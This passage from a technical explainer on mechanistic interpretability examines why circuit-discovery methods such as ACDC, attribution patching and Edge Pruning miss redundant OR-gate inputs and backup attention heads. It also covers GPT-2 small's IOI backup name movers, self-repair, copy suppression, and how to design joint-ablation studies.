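Cutting A → output changes what the output receives from A, but B still receives the clean value of A through its own edge, so B stays at 0 and does not compensate. The search therefore treats A as essential and B as useless, whichever edge it tests first, and then deletes everything that feeds only B.

If the search ablated whole components instead of edges, removing A would also change B's input, B would rise to 1, and A would look dispensable. The search would then delete A and keep B, provided it tested A first. Removing edges gives a more detailed circuit, but it can prevent the compensation that would have revealed the backup.

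### Gradient scores at a saturated gate

ACDC runs the model once for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used a much cheaper approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge carrying the value e, the score is

(e_corrupted − e_clean) × ∂L/∂e

where L is the performance metric and the derivative comes from the clean run. The derivative gives the effect of a very small change in e, and multiplying it by the full change assumes that the effect grows in a straight line. When e is a vector, the product is a dot product. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give the scores for all edges at once. The researcher keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

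In the toy OR gate, x and y are both 1 on the clean prompt, so 1 − x − y is −1. ReLU is flat there, so the derivative with respect to each input is 0, and each input's score is (0 − 1) × 0 = 0. HISP, as Conmy and colleagues adapted it, uses essentially the same formula, which explains why it found neither head.

In the two-chain network, the derivative for every edge in both chains passes through the gate, so all six scores are 0. Only the OR → output edge gets a nonzero score. EAP therefore does worse here than ACDC, which keeps one working chain.

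A zero gradient can have two causes, which call for different remedies. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses the one-input function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). If x is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting x lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the derivative at x = 2 is 0, so the gradient misses a large ablation effect. At the OR gate, ablating one input has no effect, so the gradient estimates the ablation effect correctly, but that effect doesn't show whether the input matters.

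Work on improving gradient scores often only brings them closer to the results of patching one component at a time, which gives zero for both inputs of an OR gate. *AtP* (2024), for example, proposes corrections for two ways in which gradients miss components that real patching would find. One is saturated attention, where the weights a head gives to different tokens barely respond to small changes. The other is cancellation between positive and negative effects.

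However, *AtP* also includes a check that could detect OR gates. It sets aside the components with high scores, then patches random subsets of the rest together. If each remaining component has a 50% chance of being in a subset, any given pair appears together in about a quarter of the subsets. If that pair forms an OR gate, those subsets would show its joint effect.

EAP's estimates are also rough in ordinary cases. Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in real patching effects on a small model that completes Python documentation. EAP still did better overall than ACDC at recovering circuits already found by hand. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. For the toy OR gate, this would be worse than ACDC alone, because EAP could discard both inputs before ACDC tested either.

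### What integrated gradients add

Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, averages the derivative along a straight path from the corrupted values to the clean ones. For input x, the score is

(x_clean − x_corrupted) × average of ∂f/∂x along the path

At the OR gate, the path runs from (0,0) to (1,1), with x = y = α as α rises from 0 to 1. The output is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α). Until α reaches ½, the output rises and its derivative with respect to x is 1. After that, the output is flat and the derivative is 0. The derivative averages ½ along the path, so x scores 0.5. By symmetry, y also scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full change in output.

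The same calculation for the other gates gives:

| Gate | Formula | Derivative at (1,1) | Derivative at (0,0) | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND | ReLU(x + y − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Additive | (x + y)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients detect both inputs of all three gates but cannot distinguish the gates from each other. That requires comparing the clean and corrupted ends of the path, which is the idea behind combining noising and denoising.

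DeepLIFT also gives each input of this OR gate a score of 0.5, because it divides the total change in the ReLU's output by the total change in its input. Shrikumar and colleagues, who developed the method, connect such scores to Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. The first OR input added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each averages 0.5. Greedy search uses only one order, so it gives one input all the credit.

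Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined integrated gradients with EAP in a method called EAP-IG. It averages the derivative over a few points, usually the five at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If x and y moved as in the calculation above, each OR input would score 0.4 instead of 0.5, because the derivative is 1 at two of the five points. In a real model, x and y may follow a different path, because EAP-IG moves the input token encodings in a straight line but the activations computed from them may not follow one.

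Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied EAP-IG to four models, and then again after removing the first circuit.

Each input to an OR gate gets less credit as the number of inputs grows. With n identical inputs, the output reaches its ceiling at α = 1/n, so each input scores 1/n, which may fall below the cut-off. With six or more inputs, the output is already flat at α = 0.2, so a five-point average again gives every input a score of zero.

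Integrated gradients can also miss an input when the gate takes a maximum instead of a capped sum. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that some attribution rules give all the credit for min(x, y) to the smaller input. Likewise, the larger input gets all the credit for max(x, y). If x is 1 and y is 0.9 on the clean prompt, and both are 0 on the corrupted prompt, x is larger all along the path, so y scores 0. Yet if x is removed, y preserves 90% of the output. Averaging y's contribution over both orders of adding the inputs would give it a score of 0.45.

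Integrated gradients miss a dormant backup B because B is 0 on both the clean and corrupted prompts. The score for B → output is the average derivative times the difference between these two values, so it is zero. B is briefly active along the path between the prompts, reaching 0.25 halfway, but this doesn't change the score.

EAP and EAP-IG both give a nonzero score to another edge, A → B, which is a trace of the backup. When only that edge is corrupted, B receives 0 from A and rises to 1, while A still sends 1 to the output, so the output becomes 2. But the edge B → output scores zero. If the circuit omits that edge, B is removed too, because Hanna and colleagues' clean-up step removes any component with no outgoing edge in the finished circuit. A researcher who inspected the raw scores would be more likely to notice the backup than one who looked only at the final circuit.

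### Learned masks

Greedy search fixes its decisions one at a time, and gradient scores treat each edge separately. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, criticise both approaches for neglecting how edges interact. Their method, Edge Pruning, adjusts all the edges together. Each edge has a mask value z between 0 and 1, and the receiving component gets

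z × clean value + (1 − z) × corrupted value

Edge Pruning trains the masks and keeps the model's weights fixed. It minimises the KL divergence between the circuit and the full model, plus a penalty that pushes towards a target number of removed edges, and then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. On a varied version of IOI, its circuits had 2.65 times fewer edges than those of the next-best method and were equally faithful.

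Joint training takes account of the interaction at an OR gate, but the penalty turns that interaction into a reason to delete an input. Suppose that each kept edge costs λ and a wrong output costs 1. The total costs are:

| Inputs kept | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2λ | 2λ |
| One | λ | 1 + λ |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

For the OR gate, keeping one input minimizes the objective whenever the edge penalty λ is between 0 and 1. Keeping both inputs minimizes it only if λ is 0. For the AND gate, keeping both inputs is optimal if λ is below ½, and removing both is optimal if λ is above ½.

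If both masks start at 1, the OR gate is saturated, so lowering them doesn't initially increase the error, and the penalty lowers both. Once their sum falls to 1, lowering them further damages the output, and one can stay high only if the other falls. Small differences in starting values or random sampling during training then determine which input survives. SP's result on the toy model, where it found one of the two heads, fits this account.

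### Which methods find which gates

Chen and colleagues sort these methods into three families and work out which inputs each family can recover, depending on whether it uses noising or denoising. They call methods such as EAP "linear estimation". In this table, "some" means that the method finds part of a gate, such as one input out of two:

| Direction | Method | AND | OR | Additive | Faithful | Complete |
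|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Greedy search | All | Some | All | Yes | No |
| Noising | Linear estimation | All | None | All | No | No |
| Noising | Learned mask | All | Some | All | Yes | No |
| Denoising | Greedy search | Some | All | All | No | Yes |
| Denoising | Linear estimation | None | All | All | No | No |
| Denoising | Learned mask | Some | All | All | No | Yes |

Greedy search and learned masks are faithful under noising because one input is enough to operate an OR gate. Linear estimation loses both inputs, and therefore the gate. Chen and colleagues confirmed the gate results on small transformers like the one above, using ACDC for greedy search, EAP for linear estimation and Edge Pruning for learned masks. EAP-IG does not fit the row for linear estimation because it can give credit to both inputs of a saturated OR gate.

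Results from GPT-2 small agree with the classification. On three tasks, adding denoising made EAP's circuits clearly more faithful but had little effect on the faithfulness of ACDC's or Edge Pruning's. One would expect this if EAP had been losing whole OR gates and the other two methods only spare inputs.

If greedy search and learned masks choose arbitrarily between OR inputs, their circuits should also vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, using noising alone instead of both noising and denoising increased the disagreement by 21.8 edges for ACDC, 89.6 for Edge Pruning and only 4.7 for EAP, which does not choose between OR inputs.

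The large figure for Edge Pruning probably overstates the role of OR gates, because the method's two-direction version averages two separately trained masks. That would make the results more stable even in a network with no OR gates.

ACDC (with zero ablation) and Edge Pruning both perfectly recovered the circuits of the same two Tracr programs, but both drop an input to a toy OR gate. This supports the previous section's warning about testing on Tracr models.

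### A minimal circuit has no room for a spare

Even a better search algorithm might drop one of the two inputs, because many researchers define a circuit in a way that excludes it. Hanna and colleagues, for example, describe the usual target as the minimal subgraph whose behaviour is faithful to the whole model. In the two-chain network, either chain plus the OR → output edge is a faithful subgraph with four edges. The full network is equally faithful but has seven edges, so it is not minimal.

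Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this target precise. They define four levels of minimality for a faithful circuit:

- In a quasi-minimal circuit, there is at least one component or edge whose removal breaks faithfulness.
- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single one breaks it.
- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group breaks it.
- In a cardinally minimal circuit, the number of parts is the smallest possible.

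The four-edge circuit meets every standard, while the full two-chain network meets only the weakest, and only because the OR → output edge is essential.

Greedy deletion provably always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This condition holds for the two-chain network, so ACDC's result there is the best possible for the task it was given. Changing the deletion order or adding computing power would not make it return both chains.

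Stronger guarantees of faithfulness do not change this. Hadad and colleagues use software that can prove a circuit matches the model over a whole range of inputs, not just the sampled ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 46.5% of the circuits from ordinary sampling passed this test, compared with all of those from the proof-based search. But if each of two chains matches the model over the whole range, the minimal circuit still omits one of them.

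They also define a blocking set, a group of parts whose removal breaks every circuit. Blocking sets do preserve information about the spare. In the two-chain network, the edge OR → output is a blocking set by itself. Every other minimal blocking set contains one edge from each chain, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 more.

Hadad and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that shares at least one part with every blocking set. Here it must include OR → output. If it leaves out any edge of the a chain, it must include every edge of the b chain, because each of them forms a blocking pair with the missing edge. The smallest circuit therefore again has four edges. But the ten minimal blocking sets together contain all seven edges, so a researcher who kept the full list would know about both chains. Finding that list takes a lot of computation. In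 their experiments on small image models, Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three parts.

An alternative is to reward completeness as well as faithfulness, but the result depends on how the researcher measures completeness. The quicker test from the first section removes the whole circuit and checks whether the task fails. ACDC's four-edge circuit passes this test because removing it also removes OR → output, which both chains need. Wang and colleagues' original test detects the omission, as it did for the parallel chains in the first section.

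Redundancy also means that a network may have several minimal circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives backup behaviour as one reason the circuit a method returns may not uniquely identify the mechanism. The two-chain network has exactly two minimal circuits, and a reader shown only one of them could not tell that the other exists.

### Whether the toy problem deserves priority

Conmy and colleagues reported the OR-gate failure themselves and wrote that many easy fixes exist. They argued that future work should instead concentrate on explaining real language models, where it is less clear which improvements will help most. They cited EAP as an example, since it had proved very effective in practice without being any better at finding OR gates.

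The evidence that EAP is effective at finding backup pathways is weaker than it looks, because Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how well it recovered circuits that people had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues warn that those reference circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones. If a reference circuit omits a backup pathway, the evaluation counts finding that pathway as a false positive and doesn't penalize missing it.

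In the toy model, reversing the order of edge removal and combining the two results would find both heads, and so would denoising. Neither of these easy fixes finds the dormant backup, though, which is the kind of backup researchers have documented in real language models.

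## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small, found by removing a group

The best-documented backup components in a language model are a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found them in 2022 while studying the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When they removed the three heads that seemed to supply the answer, the model's score hardly fell.

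### How the model picks the right name

A simple procedure solves the task: list the names in the sentence, discard any name that appears twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced something close to this procedure through 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at each token which token came before it |
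| Duplicate token | 3 | Register at the second "John" that the name has already appeared |
| Induction | 4 | Register the same thing by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the repeated subject |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | In most cases, raise the logit of "Mary" once the name movers are gone |

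They worked backwards from the output using path patching. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they replaced its output with its output on a sentence with three different names, but only along routes that reach the logits without passing through another head. They froze every other head at its original output so that none could react to the change.

Three heads had large positive direct effects: L9H6 (head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0), L9H9 and L10H0. On average, they gave the correct name 59% of their attention. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated each head's output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. L10H7 and L11H10 had large negative effects and lowered the logit of whichever name they attended to.

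### Removing all three name movers

Most of the groups contain several heads with similar roles, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They mean-ablated the three known name movers together, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had previously made small positive contributions were now the main contributors. The two negative heads did less harm than before, and L10H7 even began to help.

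To choose the backup heads, Wang and colleagues set aside any head that already belonged to another group. They kept the eight remaining heads whose direct effect after the knockout exceeded 2%. They call this choice arbitrary, but say that the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. The eight heads are a mixed group:

- L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 behave much like name movers.
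- L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both.
- L11H2 attends more to "John" and mainly promotes it, which is the wrong answer.
- L9H7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

The 2% rule selects heads by how much they do after the knockout, whether or not they do more than before. It selects L9H0 and L9H7, even though they cannot be dormant backups of the kind described in the first section. Both are in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so neither head receives input from a name mover, and removing the name movers cannot change what it writes.

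The other backup heads matter more. In a later test, Wang and colleagues started with the 26-head circuit, which scored 2.62 in this experiment, and removed heads one after another. Removing the three name movers changed the score to 2.26, then 1.91, then 2.11. With the name movers gone, removing six of the backup heads in turn lowered it to 0.81. This drop of 1.30 is more than twice the 0.51 lost by removing the name movers. The remaining two backup heads, L9H0 and L11H9, accounted for only 0.04 each, even in a test designed to show their effect.

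Gong and colleagues, who later recovered most of the backup group with an automated search, also repeated the knockout. Removing the three name movers changed the logit difference by 0.28, about 11% of the original 2.57. Removing the name movers and all eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

### Comparing the circuit and the model under the same removals

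The discovery suggested that other parts could be missing from the circuit too, so Wang and colleagues ran the completeness test from the first section, removing the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model. They tested their own circuit and a "naive" 13-head circuit that omits the backup heads, the negative heads, two induction heads and one duplicate token head.

The naive circuit is better than the 26-head circuit if judged on faithfulness alone. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. This is probably partly because the naive circuit has no negative heads to lower its score. A circuit can omit every backup head and still score very well on faithfulness.

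Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways:

| How they chose K | Gap for the 26-head circuit | Gap for the naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random subsets | Small | Large |
| One whole group of heads | Small | Large |
| Greedy search for a large gap | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |

Removing a whole group is the most direct way to show that a circuit is missing backup heads. If the removed group K is the three name movers, the naive circuit has no heads left to copy the name, but the full model still has its backup heads. The 26-head circuit also includes those backup heads, so its score stays close to the model's.

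The greedy search started with an empty K. At each step, it sampled ten heads at random from the circuit and added one of them to K to make the gap as large as possible. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses a slightly different rule, adding the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score.) The largest gap was 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference, so by this test the 26-head circuit is also badly incomplete.

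Wang and colleagues could not say what was missing. The greedy sets mix heads from different groups. One contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, so it doesn't suggest a particular missing role. The figure of 3.09 is only a lower bound on the worst gap, because the search added heads one at a time and could have missed heads that matter only in combination, just as greedy circuit searches do.

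### Early explanations of the compensation

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favours networks that can work without them. McGrath and colleagues later found similar compensation, which they named the Hydra effect, in a model trained without dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout could still contribute to it in models trained that way.

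McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct effect on the logits with its total effect, the change in the logits when they ablated the layer and let everything after it respond. The total effect was smaller on most prompts and in most layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

They described two simple ways this could happen. Let u be the input, let x = u be the component's normal output, and let the result be y = x + f, where f is the response of later components:

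- In erasure, f = −x. The later components cancel x, so y is 0 whether or not x is present.
- In self-repair, f is 0 when x has its normal value and u when x is missing. The result is u in both cases.

Ablating x has no effect on y in either case, but only self-repair involves a backup. The model showed both patterns. After an ablation, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more, while late MLP layers that had been lowering the predicted token's logit lowered it less. The attention response was more important after ablations in early layers. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP layers lowering the logit less. The earlier figure of about 70% combines the two effects, so it does not measure how much backups compensate.

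Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families. It was incomplete on average but varied greatly between tokens, and removing a head sometimes raised the correct token's logit. They concluded that a single clear explanation was unlikely.

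One of the mechanisms they identified is the rescaling step before the logits, called LayerNorm, which the first section introduced. Let S be the number by which the network divides the stream before the ablation, and S′ the number afterwards. If no other component changes its output, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

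The amount of this repair depends on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in a small model, Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Ablating the head reduced the scale on 91% of those tokens when its output was replaced with a resampled one, 99% with the mean, and 100% with zeros.

They also traced erasure to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the most important neuron in the final layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens they tested. But the neurons responsible change with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens.

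### Copy suppression and the two kinds of response

Researchers understand fairly well how the negative heads respond to the name movers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studied one of these heads, L10H7, on ordinary text. When earlier layers favour a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favour another "love", and L10H7 suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output.

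On IOI sentences, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", and the negative heads partly cancel the increase. If the name movers are gone, there is less to cancel. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads. The two negative heads supplied 39% of the total, almost all of it through copy suppression. The backup heads respond in the opposite way:

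| Head type | Attention to a name that the name movers are copying | What it does to a name it attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | More | Lowers its logit |
| Backup | Less | Raises its logit |

After the knockout, the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and suppress it less, while the backup heads attend to it more and copy it more. Both changes raise the logit difference.

It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. To test whether they respond to the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary", McDougall and colleagues removed that part from the signal that reaches the later heads. This made little difference to most of the backup heads, so the important information must be elsewhere in the name movers' output, but the researchers did not identify it.

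Rushing and Nanda suggested a broader explanation, which they called the iterative inference hypothesis. Several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. As evidence, they found that the backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text without any ablation. The backup heads also began to move names on IOI sentences when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. On this account, "backup" describes what a head does on IOI sentences, not a permanent role. The hypothesis does not fit every head, since they observed that previous token and induction heads do not seem to have replacements.

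### Head-by-head measurements from 2026

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts to measure the NIE (the damage from noising a head), PIE (the recovery from denoising it) and INT (NIE minus PIE) of every attention head in GPT-2 small. The corrupted prompt in each pair had new names, with none repeated.

The name mover L9H9 has a PIE of 2.575, the highest of all 144 heads, but its INT of −2.281 leaves an NIE of only 0.294, which ranks 12th. Restoring this head in a corrupted run recovers a large part of the behaviour, while removing it from a clean run does little damage. NIE is even more misleading for L9H6, another name mover, whose PIE of 1.085 is the second highest. Removing L9H6 raises the logit difference by 0.473, which puts it 142nd by NIE. A search that ranked heads by signed noising damage would place it among the heads most harmful to the task.

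The four backup heads that resemble name movers also drop, from between 4th and 12th by PIE to between 15th and 128th by NIE. High recovery and low damage are what one would expect from the inputs of an OR gate. If the name movers were the other inputs, each backup head should do more once they are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ablating the three name movers together and measuring each backup head's NIE again. The last column adds their interaction value to the original NIE:

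| Backup head | PIE | NIE | NIE without the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | 0.481 | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| L10H6 | 0.309 | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| L10H1 | 0.257 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| L9H0 | 0.076 | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| L9H7 | 0.154 | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| L10H2 | 0.126 | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| L11H9 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| L11H2 | −0.361 | −0.359 | 0.237 |

Three of the four heads that resemble name movers, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, have almost the same effect as before, so their negative INT must come from interactions with other parts of the model. L10H2's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, as a backup's should, although its INT is only −0.07. L11H2 changes the most, from harming the task to helping it, yet its INT is close to zero. Selecting backup heads by INT alone would therefore have picked the wrong ones.

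L11H2 also shows why it can be necessary to remove a whole group. Its interaction with L9H9 alone, the strongest name mover, is 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero, but its interaction with all three name movers together is 0.596.

These results are compatible with the original discovery because the two studies measured different effects. Wang and colleagues froze later heads to measure direct effects, and used average activations for the knockout. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let later heads respond and used activations from one corrupted prompt. A backup head may write more of the correct name after the knockout while a later head cancels the increase. The values are also averages over prompts, and for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE exceeded the absolute value of its average.

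### Brakes that look like spares

The largest change that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report after removing the name movers is in L10H7, a negative head that is not one of the eight backups. Its NIE rises by 1.52, from −1.25 to +0.27, while the changes in the eight backup heads add up to about 1.06. These figures do not add exactly, but they suggest that the model still performs the task at least as much because L10H7's negative effect disappears as because the backup heads take over.

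A brake can produce the same positive interaction as an OR gate. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds some amount to a logit while a later one subtracts 70% of it. If the first component outputs 1, the damages are:

| Removed | First component | Brake | Output | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| First component | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Brake | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.7 |
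| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The interaction is 0.3 − 0.3 − (−0.7) = +0.7. However, nothing can replace the first component, because the output is 0 whenever it is missing. The brake's negative single damage distinguishes it from an input of an OR gate, since removing either input of an OR gate does not improve performance.

Two heads can also have a positive interaction when neither could do the other's job. In the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the interaction between the S-inhibition head L8H6 and the negative head L10H7 is +0.630. Without L8H6, L10H7 has less of the correct name to suppress, so it does about half as much harm. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative head have positive interactions. The 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a previous token, duplicate token or induction head all have negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503, which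 is the AND pattern one would expect from successive steps in a chain.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation works like a brake. Instead of only removing a component, they varied the strength of its signal, λ. At λ = 1 the component has its clean value, at λ = −1 it has its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between them. They found that a later component's contribution to the answer roughly follows a straight line:

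contribution = own + γλ

Here, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the first component, and γ is the strength of the connection. If γ is negative, the later component is a counterweight and contributes more as the signal weakens. A backup that switched on only when something failed would produce a bend in the line.

In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads the intervention could reach followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues also tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements are true. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. They selected these 81 for promoting or suppressing words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ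 elsewhere.

A component that follows a straight line can still be a dormant backup. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the component contributes 0 in the intact model, 0.5 when the signal is halfway and 1 when it is fully reversed, so it is inactive until the first component is changed. The dormant backup in the first section, B = 1 − A, is also a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about how compensation works, but not about whether single ablation can miss it.

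They also found that LayerNorm rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in the larger models, compared with Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30%. The two studies used different models and measures, so both figures may be correct.

GPT-2 small may be unusual in how little its neighbouring layers oppose each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, but not in GPT-2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. When they amplified a layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed that output, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in early layers. They caution that this response to removal may be a separate kind of self-repair.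 Still, compensation in newer models may involve more opposition between neighbouring layers than the IOI heads suggest.

### Removing every head does less damage than removing the circuit

If the rest of GPT-2 small were a spare for the IOI circuit, removing it as well should make things worse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the opposite:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
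| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating only the circuit, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52, whereas an OR gate would make it positive.

Only attention heads can carry information from one position to another, so when all 144 are corrupted, nothing about Mary or John reaches the end of the sentence. The logit difference should then average about zero, which means that the drop of 3.68 is roughly the model's whole score. Ablating only the circuit lowers the logit difference by about 1.07 more than ablating all the heads, so the remaining 118 heads must be pushing the model towards "John", the wrong name, even though they help it when the circuit is working.

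The quicker completeness test removes only the whole circuit and records the net result, so heads that push towards the wrong answer can hide a remaining backup. The IOI circuit passes this test easily, because the model does worse than chance without it. But Wang and colleagues' greedy search had already found sets of heads that show the circuit is badly incomplete.

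## Removing pairs and groups, and how to read the joint effect

The IOI researchers found GPT-2 small's backup heads by removing three name movers together. The joint damage from a knockout like this means little unless a researcher compares it with the damage from removing each member alone and the damage from removing other components of the same kind. Several studies from 2026 treat joint knockouts as evidence of redundancy, but in most of them one of these comparisons is missing or supports a different conclusion.

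### Designing a joint knockout

A researcher needs a reason other than joint damage for choosing a set. The heads in it might have the same role, similar attention patterns, or weights that suggest they communicate. Anyone who tries thousands of sets and keeps the most harmful will find some that do a lot of damage by chance.

The next step is to remove each member alone, then all of them in one run, with the same prompts and replacement values throughout. For a pair, the interaction is the joint damage minus the sum of the individual damages. For a larger set, the same subtraction gives the sum of all pairwise and higher-order interactions within it, and these interactions can cancel out. Suppose a set contains both inputs of an OR gate and both inputs of an AND gate, and each gate contributes one unit of performance. Removing either OR input alone does 0 damage, removing either AND input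 alone does 1, and removing all four does 2. The individual damages also sum to 2, so the difference is zero even though neither gate is additive. Testing smaller subsets, such as the two inputs of each gate, would reveal both interactions.

The difference between the joint damage and the sum of the individual damages is a safer measure than their ratio. In an OR gate the sum is close to zero, so a small measurement error can greatly change the ratio or make it negative.

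Removing many components at once also puts later layers into states they rarely reach in normal use, which can harm the output even if the components are unrelated. To measure this general damage, researchers remove random sets with the same number of components in each layer as the original set. They match by layer because an early component feeds more of the network than a late one.

Most studies that use random sets compare only the joint damage. This shows whether the chosen set matters more than others, but a test for redundancy should also compare the interactions. Suppose the chosen set does 40 points of joint damage and its single damages sum to 10, so the interaction is 30. If random sets with the same sum do 35 points of joint damage, their interaction is 25, and most of the chosen set's interaction is general damage.

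The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If the chosen set were no different from the random sets, it would still rank first one time in six when compared with five of them, and one time in 20 when compared with 19.

### Ye's sorting transformers

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports one of the largest gaps between the damage from single and joint ablation. Ye trained transformers with four layers, each with four heads and an MLP, to sort lists of 3 to 7 integers, and tested them on lists of 8 to 11. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right. Ye repeated the training with ten random seeds, which give the model different starting weights, and for each seed chose a list length at which the model's accuracy was neither very high nor very low.

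Ye ranked the 20 components by the size of the loss gradient on their weights, and again by the damage from ablating them. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.27 on sorting, against 0.72 on the simpler task of reversing a list. Ye calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by damage, and a "Hidden Hero" if the reverse is true. The Bloats did little damage one at a time but much more together:

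| Seed | Accuracy before ablation (%) | Mean drop from removing one Bloat (points) | Drop from removing them jointly (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 78 | 9.0 | 14 |
| 123 | 78 | 4.0 | 52 |
| 456 | 65 | 9.5 | 41 |
| 789 | 64 | 1.3 | 36 |
| 1010 | 66 | 2.5 | 61 |
| 2020 | 67 | 3.6 | 53 |
| 3030 | 72 | −1.3 | 10 |
| 4040 | 73 | −0.5 | 73 |
| 5050 | 72 | 1.0 | 26 |
| 6060 | 72 | 2.7 | 72 |
| Mean | | 3.1 | 43.8 |

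Ye divides the joint drop of 43.8 by the mean single drop of 3.1 and reports that joint ablation does 14 times as much damage as the individual results predict. However, the individual results predict the sum of the single drops, not their mean. Removing four components that don't interact would do four times the mean damage without any redundancy.

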